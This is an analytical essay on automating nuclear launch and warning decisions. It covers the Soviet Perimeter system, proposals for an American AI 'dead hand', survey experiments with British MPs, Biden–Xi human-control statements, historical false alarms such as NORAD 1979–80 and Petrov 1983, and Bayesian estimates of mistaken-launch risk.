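The Soviet Union went furthest towards letting a machine order a launch. Its Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describe much the same sequence:

1. Someone activates the system, presumably in a crisis.
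2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still works.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and passes launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit the order to fire to the remaining missiles.

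On this account Perimeter was not fully automatic, because people had to act at the last step. Sources differ over how much choice these officers had. They would have known only that a nuclear weapon had exploded and that nobody in Moscow was answering, and they would have been trained in what to do next. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but outsiders can't check whether that is true or whether Russia has since automated more of it.

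| Arrangement | Who has authority | Who can physically fire | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US instructions of 1959 | A few top commanders | Their crews; few weapons had coded locks | An attack, with no time or no way to ask the president |
| British letters | The prime minister, or the captain if the letter allows it | The captain and several crew members | Evidence that the government is gone |
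| Pakistani field weapons | Officially, only the national leadership | Nobody in the field until warheads arrive | Not publicly known |
| Perimeter | Bunker officers, after the leaders' link fails | The same officers, through command rockets | Activation, a nuclear explosion and a dead link |

A false report of incoming missiles could not have set off Perimeter, because the system required a real nuclear explosion. But an accident with a Soviet warhead or a single terrorist bomb could have caused one, and a power failure at the wrong moment could have cut the communications link. Dispersing nuclear weapons during a crisis makes such an accident more likely, just when leaders have most reason to turn the system on.

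### Does automatic retaliation let leaders wait?

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued after the Cold War that it was meant to restrain his own side. A Soviet leader who knew that the country would retaliate even if he died could wait to find out whether a warning was true. That purpose would also explain why Moscow kept Perimeter secret. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recalls the complaint in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. Although a secret system can't deter an enemy, it can still reassure the leaders who have it. But Soviet officials kept most military matters secret, so the secrecy is only weak evidence for Yarynich's account.

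The argument holds for the invented force described earlier if its weapons can stay hidden but most of them would never receive an order. An automatic system that reached 90% of them would then help as much as pre-delegation did in that example. The state could expect to retaliate with more warheads than its leaders think they need, so they would not have to act on an uncertain warning.

Automatic release protects the order to fire but not the weapons. It therefore eases the pressure to launch on warning when leaders fear a decapitation strike, but not when they fear that a rival can find their weapons. If a rival's AI could find the submarines and launchers, too few weapons would survive for the automatic system to fire, and the leaders would have almost as much reason to launch the silo missiles on warning as they would without automatic release.

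Soviet silos that could fire within minutes of a nearby nuclear explosion would have given Perimeter something to launch, but Moscow did not trust the system enough to give up the option of firing earlier. In 2018, more than 30 years after Perimeter entered service, Putin still promised to strike back once Russia was certain that missiles were on their way. Perimeter may have made Soviet or Russian leaders more patient during a particular alarm, but there is no public record of a leader who waited because of it.

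### The proposal for an American version

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that the United States should consider building its own "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz). They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave a president too little time to respond, so that an enemy could cripple the command system before anyone gave an order. War on the Rocks published their follow-up, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in March 2024.

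Lowther and McGiffin's worry about time is reasonable, since Blair also expected stealthy cruise missiles to arrive without warning. But such an attack would not destroy the submarines at sea, which could wait while a successor took office. The United States can therefore delay the decision that Lowther and McGiffin would automate.

Their system would also struggle with the weapons that prompted it. If a cruise missile escapes every sensor, the software has nothing to act on until the warhead explodes, and sensors like Perimeter's could detect the explosion without AI. Software that acted on fainter, earlier signs would launch on warning without a president's decision. Tom Nichols, then a professor at the US Naval War College, harshly criticized the idea, largely because it might lead to an accidental launch and an unintended war.

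Perimeter followed fixed rules simple enough for an engineer to check on paper. A machine-learning system would instead need examples to learn from, and because nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, its designers would have to train it on simulations that reflect their own guesses. Its speed could also leave nobody time to correct an error before an irreversible launch. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes before the market recovered.

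### Who would be most tempted?

Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It is plausible, though they do not claim it, that such states are the most likely to automate. A state that expects its position to improve can wait for quieter submarines or more robust communications, but one that is falling behind expects to be weaker by the time those arrive, and software is cheaper. This fits Horowitz's view that states with less confidence in their second strike will take more risks with AI.

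The best example is North Korea, whose September 2022 law provides for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike, but this matters less to a potential attacker than the threat itself. Pakistan is a counter-example because it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though it is weaker than India and has reason to fear decapitation.

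Rendall and colleagues grant that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people, but they think it could miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of military strategy, who thinks a machine programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also warn that adversaries can manipulate AI systems. A state that automates because it is falling behind its rival would be most exposed to this, since the rival would probably have better AI and could use it to find ways to fool the system.

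### What automated threats did to British opinion

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a different reason to automate launch decisions, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. A computer doesn't factor in retaliation unless programmed to, so giving it the decision might convince an opponent that the threat is real.

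Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he kept the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

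The first study put this to members of the public, about half of whom read each version. The second softened the wording by removing the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third gave the softened wording to members of parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
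| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | 39.1% if automated, 38.5% if not (no significant difference) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower if automated; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Slightly lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower if automated |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | 28.2% against 26.3% (no significant difference) |

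The public found automated threats more credible, but the MPs did not. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz's summary for a general audience, describes automated threats as more credible without separating the two groups, which is broader than their results support. The MPs were still more willing to back down when the threat was automated. They may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or they may have found it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to something unprecedented. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten people, so another sample might produce a much smaller effect.

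In Out of the Loop, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit nuclear threat raised that estimate by about four points, and automation added less than one point.

The scenario also favoured automation, because participants knew for certain that the machine was on, whereas in a real crisis the other side would have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders without a secure second strike might automate to deter a decapitation attack, an argument they trace to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. Their experiments did not test this, because the threat in the scenario was offensive. But a state that had built a system to guarantee retaliation would only need to change its trigger to make threats like Putin's.

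### What Biden and Xi affirmed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, describes this as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of the meeting rather than an agreement. The statement was still unusual, because China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. American thinking had also changed quickly. Chris McGuire, another former official, recalls that when he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon colleagues wondered why anyone would do that.

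The sentence covers only the decision itself. The American commitment of 2022 is wider. It promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026. Under the narrower wording, AI could interpret the warning, rank the options and transmit the order, leaving a leader only a few minutes to approve a recommendation.

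The Biden–Xi statement on human control does not rule out pre-delegation, because an officer given launch authority is human. Perimeter, as most sources describe it, would also be consistent with the statement. A government could even claim that a leader who switches on a fully automatic system has made a human decision in advance. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" would exclude that, since it requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, whereas a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared understanding of these terms, and the Biden–Xi statement includes no way to verify compliance.

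Russia did not join the statement. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on military AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. In January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had made no pledge on nuclear weapons like those of the other major powers. Russia has since moved closer to one, claiming in a report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a system built to work after those leaders are dead, unless Russia counts their decision to switch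 it on as oversight.

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The following month its executive director, Daryl Kimball, called the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. India and Pakistan have made statements similar to those of the five major powers. The association lists no such statements from Israel or North Korea.

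## How do false alarms arise, and how likely is one to end in a launch?

Human control over launch prevents a machine from firing on its own, but a leader can still believe a false warning. By the late 1970s American officers were examining dozens of possible attacks a year and dismissing nearly all of them within minutes. The danger of a mistaken launch depends on how often alarms occur, how long they stay unresolved and how ready leaders are to believe them.

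### Where the alarms come from

Sunlight, weather and events on the ground can produce a signal like that of a missile's exhaust in a warning satellite's sensors. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* also lists training exercises and equipment malfunctions as events that a government could misread as an attack.

After a run of failures in 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the American system sorted its alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference" to examine ambiguous data. If the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would then have included the president.

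In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences, on matters such as changes to the sensors, and 78 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. They held 69 more of these threat-related conferences in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, and no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

Two of the four alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and registered it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the White House officer who later opposed the launch-under-attack option, at four in the morning. He told his superior that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M.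 Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. For one of them, computers calculated a possible impact area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The other two alarms came from NORAD's own computers.

### The test software of November 1979

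On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Engineers had been testing new computers with software that simulated one, and the simulated data had reached the live warning display. The system then automatically sent the warning to other command posts.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a declassified White House file, includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter on an incident in which NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and radars, and within a minute they noticed that these had detected nothing. They ruled the warning false in less than six minutes, but by then NORAD had sent up ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him.

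Nobody ever explained how the test data reached the display, and NORAD's commander admitted that the failure could not be replicated. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) therefore calls it a distortion to say, as many accounts do, that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing, but its request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

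Some accounts also exaggerate the response of American nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert level for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he admitted several other mistakes in the same top-secret report. The later accounts may have confused this alarm with those of June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines.

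Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter to complain that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top American leaders had not known of it at the time. Journalists later asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with their own. An American official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

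### The faulty circuit of 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a circuit in a communications computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. On 28 May a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed 2 missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes the command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes its screen showed 2,020 missiles again. The Pentagon's screen began to show missiles after 12 minutes, including 220 that had supposedly landed.

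Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three clues:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. The crew of an airborne command post in the Pacific followed the procedure for such a conference and took off, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

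Engineers installed a program to catch the error, but the same thing happened on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

A 46-cent chip probably caused the alarms, as the press reported, although Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The press explanation left out the message format, which allowed one bad component to produce a false attack warning. GAO blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. After the November alarm, Brown had assured Carter that an incident of that kind could not recur. He may have been right about test software, but the next false alarms had a different cause.

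Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in "no way" come close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true if GAO meant the bombers, since starting engines falls far short of launching a missile. Sagan, the political scientist who documented the mishaps of 1962, objects to the official confidence in "human safeguards". The same faults might have ended worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

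One story suggests that an alarm can reach senior officials without the doubts about it. Robert Gates, later CIA director, recounts second-hand in his memoir that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles in flight, and then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and the faulty circuit produced numbers full of 2s, though 250 is hard to explain. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski believed in an attack that officers at the screens were already doubting.

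After June, the military told Strategic Air Command's duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also directed commanders not to move forces based on unconfirmed warning data, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. Each change made an overreaction less likely but would leave bombers less time to escape a real attack.

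### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had hit the satellite's sensors at an angle that made it look like missile exhaust.

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alert was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars detected nothing. By his own account, he could be sure he was right only after about 23 minutes, when no missile had arrived.

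Horowitz and colleagues call this the most famous near-accident involving automation. Petrov could not have launched anything. His superiors and the country's leaders would have had to believe the report, and they could have waited for the radars. The Russian mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no one would have decided to launch on the evidence of a single system. Some accounts, including The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), overstate Petrov's role by saying that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union never relied on launching before the first explosion, the alarm was even further from causing a war.

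Petrov's judgement still mattered, because relations with Washington were very bad and a confirmed warning would have gone to leaders who feared a surprise attack. He was also lucky that the false alarm showed only five missiles, an attack that made little military sense. The 1979 test software simulated a full-scale attack on American command posts, bombers and silos. An officer who saw that on a single system would have had much less reason to doubt it.

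### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. Russian radar operators detected it correctly, but the rocket resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would use to order a launch. Russian forces were on higher alert for about eight minutes of the rocket's 24-minute flight. The alert ended when tracking showed the rocket was not heading for Russia.

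People often describe this as the closest the world has come to a mistaken launch since the Cold War. Specialists on Russian nuclear forces have objected that one rocket was very unlikely to provoke a launch, and that the system worked as designed by alerting the president and then establishing the truth. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, and he may have had political reasons to make the incident sound dramatic. Russia was also on fairly good terms with the United States at the time, and a radar crew that detected the same rocket during a war in Europe would have had less reason to expect a harmless explanation.

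### How much should a leader believe a warning?

Bayes' rule combines the evidence of a sensor with how likely an attack was beforehand. Let *p* be the chance that an attack begins during a watch period, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it reports an attack when there is none. The chance that a warning is true is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose *d* is 99% and *f* is 1 in 1,000. In calm times *p* might be 1 in a million. Out of a billion watch periods, 1,000 would contain an attack. The sensor would detect 990 of them but also raise about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1% of the warnings would be true.

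In a severe crisis *p* might be 1 in 100. Out of 100,000 watch periods, the same sensor, with the same picture on the screen, would detect 990 attacks and raise 99 false alarms, so about 91% of the warnings would be true.

The table adds a second sensor with the same error rates.

| What the sensors report | Chance of attack, calm times | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor warns, no second sensor | 0.1% | 91% |
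| Both warn, and their errors are independent | about 50% | 99.99% |
| Both warn, and one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both | 1% | 99% |
| Both warn, and every false alarm affects both | 0.1% | 91% |
| One warns, and an independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.001% | 9% |

In calm times, two independent warnings raise the chance that an attack is under way only to about even, because the two sensors give false warnings together about as rarely as an attack occurs. Most of that gain is lost if even a small share of false alarms affect both sensors. With eight-hour watch periods, two independent sensors would both give a false warning in the same period about once in 900 years. If one false alarm in ten affected both, this would happen about once in nine years.

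False warnings often share a cause. The faulty circuit of 1980 produced false reports of both submarine-launched and land-based missiles. Officers could reject them because the satellites and radars also sent data by routes that bypassed the circuit. An intruder in the warning network, or a single program that interpreted data from both the satellites and the radars, could remove that protection.

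The last row of the table corresponds to Petrov's situation. In a crisis, the chance of attack is 91% after a satellite warning alone, but it falls to 9% if an independent radar detects nothing. Waiting for the radar is therefore the most valuable thing a leader can do, and in Blair's American timeline that wait lasts 9 to 14 minutes from the satellite signal.

A state that doubts its second strike may not wait that long. In the earlier example of Schelling's rule, confident leaders launch at 95% and doubtful ones at 80%, so a single warning that put the probability of attack at 91% would lead only the doubtful leaders to launch. If the radar then detected nothing, they would learn only after launching that they were probably not under attack.

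### New systems, short deadlines and crises

The calculation assumes that leaders know how often their sensors err, but a new system has a short record. After 1,000 eight-hour watches, almost a year, without a false alarm, operators could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000 watches. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a warning in the crisis example would mean a 50% chance of attack, but leaders who trusted the designers' figure of 1 in 1,000 would put the chance at 91%.

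New systems also tend to fail in ways that nobody has seen before. Oko had been on full duty for only about a year when it falsely showed Petrov five incoming missiles. NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came during a computer replacement project that was years late.

A crisis can raise the error rate of an old system as well. Militaries that fear an attack may accept more false alarms, as in Schelling's warning model. Missile tests, dispersals and reconnaissance flights also produce more signals that could be mistaken for an attack. Leaders who judge the system by its low peacetime error rate would then trust its warnings too much.

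A shorter deadline leaves more alarms unresolved when leaders have to decide. Suppose a state has 78 serious alarms a year, as the United States did in 1979, and half of the remaining alarms are resolved each minute. After 12 minutes, one alarm in 4,096 would be unresolved, or about one every 50 years. After six minutes, one in 64 would be unresolved, or more than one a year.

New systems, short deadlines and crises multiply one another's effect on the risk of a mistaken launch. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is roughly the number of serious alarms, times the share still unresolved at the deadline, times the chance that leaders launch on an unresolved alarm. With invented numbers for a calm year of 2 serious alarms, a 1 in 1,000 share unresolved and a 1 in 100 chance of launch, the rate is 1 in 50,000.

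| Change | Alarms a year | Share open at deadline | Chance leaders fire | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002% |
| New warning system | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Short deadline | 2 | 2% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Crisis | 2 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.06% |
| All three | 10 | 2% | 30% | 6% |

The risk in a month-long crisis would be a twelfth of the last figure, or about 1 in 200. No single change raises the rate above 1 in 1,000. A state that doubts its second strike is likely to face all three changes, because the doubt leads it to build a warning system and shorten its deadlines, and the doubt is strongest in a crisis.

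### Estimates of the yearly risk

In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott used American data on false alarms, and on the time officers needed to resolve them, to study how often an alarm would still be unresolved when leaders had to decide whether to launch. They judged the danger serious if, during a long crisis, missiles could arrive within a few minutes.

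Their method has the advantage of starting from real alarms, but it depends heavily on the few that last longest. Although the threat assessment conference of 3 June 1980 ended after 32 minutes, officers had dismissed the data long before then, so a conference's length can overstate how long officers were in doubt. The method also needs an estimate of how likely leaders would be to launch during an unresolved alarm, which records of false alarms don't provide.

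Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that lead to a failure. In the American branch, an alarm must lead to a display conference, then a threat assessment conference, then a missile attack conference, and the president must then decide to fire. They assumed that alarms occur at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and they used ranges instead of single values for the uncertain inputs.

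The estimated yearly chance of a nuclear war started by a false alarm has a 90% range from a few in 10,000 to several in 100. If leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, the lower end drops much further and the upper end hardly changes. The highest values would imply that the world has been lucky to avoid such a war over the past half-century, while the lowest would make the danger small compared with other routes to nuclear war.

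The range is wide because of the inputs. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) assumes that command systems and launch procedures have stayed much the same since about 1975. The public American figures for serious display conferences cover only 1977 to 1983, when the number rose from 43 a year to 255, and there are no equivalent figures for Russia. A model fitted to the first year would predict about a sixth as many alarms as one fitted to the last.

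The chance that an alarm reaches the president is even less certain. None of the alarms behind the four threat assessment conferences in Hart and Goldwater's list did, but if each had a 53% chance of doing so, all four would still stop short about 5% of the time. Nobody has data on what a president does in a missile attack conference.

The assumption that alarms arrive independently is also doubtful. The alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 all came from the same component within ten days. Leaders who had just seen two false alarms might dismiss a third that was real. Brown raised that worry with Carter and wanted to make sure officers would not ignore a true alarm. Repeated alarms at the start of a real crisis might instead make an attack seem imminent.

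The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when a mistaken launch will happen. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping missile submarines further from the other side's coast, or lowering alert levels for part of the time, would reduce the risk of such a launch. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the work was done, cautions against recommending either step before checking how it would affect the risk of deliberate war.

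### What people do in the president's chair

Moritz Kütt, Tamara Patton and Sharon Weiner have used a virtual-reality experiment to try to fill the gap at the end of the fault tree, the president's decision. The participant plays the American president. Officials report that sensors have detected a large Russian missile launch, apparently aimed at the American silos. They present a short list of nuclear responses, with estimated deaths in the millions, and press for a decision within minutes.

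Most participants in the early trials chose one of the nuclear responses. This is worrying because a president could have waited and still retaliated from submarines at sea.

The experiment probably overstates how readily a real president would fire. Participants know that nobody will die, and some may assume that a scenario about a nuclear attack involves a real attack, so their *p* is much higher than a president's would be on an ordinary day. A short list of nuclear responses also steers people towards choosing one, though the briefing in Blair's timeline also consists largely of response options.

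The experiment would be more useful for studying false alarms if it varied the stated reliability of the warning. If participants launched as often when told that a warning had a 10% chance of being true as when told 90%, Bayes' rule would be a poor guide to what leaders do, though it would still describe what they ought to do.

### What decades without a launch can prove

No state has ever launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. If the United States and Russia have together faced a constant yearly risk *r* of a mistaken launch since 1975, the chance of no such launch in the 51 years to 2026 is about e^(−51*r*).

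| Yearly risk | Chance of no mistaken launch in 51 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.6% |

The record is good evidence against a 10% annual risk of a mistaken launch, and fairly good evidence against 5%. It hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, although the chance of a mistaken launch within 70 years would be just over 50% at the higher rate and about 7% at the lower.

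Averaging over the whole period also obscures the risk during crises, because nearly all of the 51 years were calm, when a false alarm is easiest to dismiss. As with the alerts that passed quietly, a few crises without a mistaken launch prove little. If there had been five crises severe enough for a false alarm to look convincing, and none had led to a mistaken launch, the risk per crisis could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. The true figure is probably far lower, because most crises pass without any serious alarm.

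The record also comes from two countries that had large submarine forces and decades of practice with their warning systems. It is weak evidence about China, whose warning satellites and radars are new.

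## Does AI make warning more reliable?

A state with new warning satellites and radars has few past alarms to learn from, and artificial intelligence would partly make up for that lack of experience. Machine learning could probably dismiss many ordinary false alarms faster than people do. It would help least with an alarm unlike any before it, and leaders who fear losing their missiles in a first strike may use the improvement to launch sooner instead of spending longer checking the alarm.

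### What the software could do

Early warning is already partly automatic. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes American software that combines raw sensor data, assesses the threat and raises an alert when a signal passes a preset threshold. Machine learning would replace the threshold with patterns learned from records of past launches and false alarms.

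A hot spot detected by an infrared satellite may be a missile's exhaust or sunlight on a cloud. Exhaust moves along a predictable curve and disappears when the engines burn out, while sunlight on a cloud does neither. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests comparing the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Software could also look for odd readings that point to broken equipment. That might have caught the faulty circuit behind the 1980 false alarms within seconds, though an ordinary program that compared the warning screens with the sensor data could have done so too.

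Faster sorting of alarms would matter most to a state with a short deadline. In the earlier example, a six-minute deadline left more than one serious alarm a year unresolved. If software resolved alarms twice as fast, the same deadline would leave about one unresolved every 50 years. This assumes that software speeds up the hard cases as much as the easy ones, which is doubtful because hard cases tend to have unfamiliar causes.

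AI can save only some of the minutes leaders need. Warning teams take a few minutes to rate the threat in Blair's timeline, and software might do it in seconds. But leaders would still have to wait for the ground radars, which cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. To gain more than a few minutes, a state has to let its leaders act on satellite data alone, relying on the software's confidence instead of radar.

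### One verdict from two sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one assessment, can be more accurate than checking each sensor separately, as the two sensors from the earlier calculation show. Each detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one watch out of 1,000. Suppose each produces a score that averages 0 when nothing is happening and 5.4 during an attack, with normal random variation (a standard deviation of 1). Under two-sensor confirmation, operators believe a warning only if both scores exceed 3.1. Fusion software reports an attack if the sum of the scores exceeds 6.7.

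Two-sensor confirmation and fusion each give about one false alarm per million watches if the sensors' errors are independent. Two-sensor confirmation misses 2% of attacks, because one of the scores may fall just short. Fusion misses only 0.2%, because a high score from one sensor makes up for a low score from the other. A government could instead use fusion to reduce false alarms by setting the threshold at 7.9. The software would then miss 2% of attacks, as the two-sensor rule does, but give only about one false alarm per 100 million watches.

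Because one sensor can make up for the other, an event the designers did not expect can cause a false alarm. Suppose that in one watch out of 10,000, sunlight raises the satellite's score to 9. The radar detects nothing and scores about 0, but the total still exceeds 6.7, so the software reports an attack.

| Method | Attacks missed | False alarms per million watches, as designed | False alarms per million watches, with the unexpected sunlight |
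|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 1% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Both must exceed their own threshold | 2% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Fused score | 0.2% | 1 | about 100 |

An officer who sees only the software's combined result can't tell whether both sensors detected missiles or one sensor was dazzled. Operators who can see the separate readings can overrule the software if they have time to check them.

A system that fuses data from several sensors can still show whether they agree. Engineers could limit how much one sensor adds to the combined score, or display each sensor's own result beside the fused one. But the software must also assess each sensor's data separately. If a satellite report leads the radar's software to rate a missile as more likely, the software may count a weaker echo as confirmation, and the radar's agreement then adds less evidence of an attack.

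### Learning what an attack looks like

Militaries have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so software can learn to recognise a launch. But it would have to learn from simulations to recognise a nuclear attack, and an automated launch system would have to learn from them too. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) lists the lack of real data among the reasons not to trust AI with nuclear decisions.

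NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken it for a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies all the data a real attack would. He may be right if the AI had received the same data as NORAD's screens. But an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars could have noticed, as some officers did, that those sensors were detecting nothing. It would also have needed training to trust the sensors over a convincing picture of an attack.

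Testing can't settle how reliable such software is. To be 95% confident of less than one false alarm per million eight-hour watches, a state would need about 2,700 years without one, so developers would have to test the software on simulations as well. Lin adds that people generally can't trace how an advanced machine-learning system reaches a conclusion, so an officer who doubts a warning can't check the reasoning behind it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* points out that nobody knows whether software would have shared Petrov's doubt that a real attack would use only five missiles.

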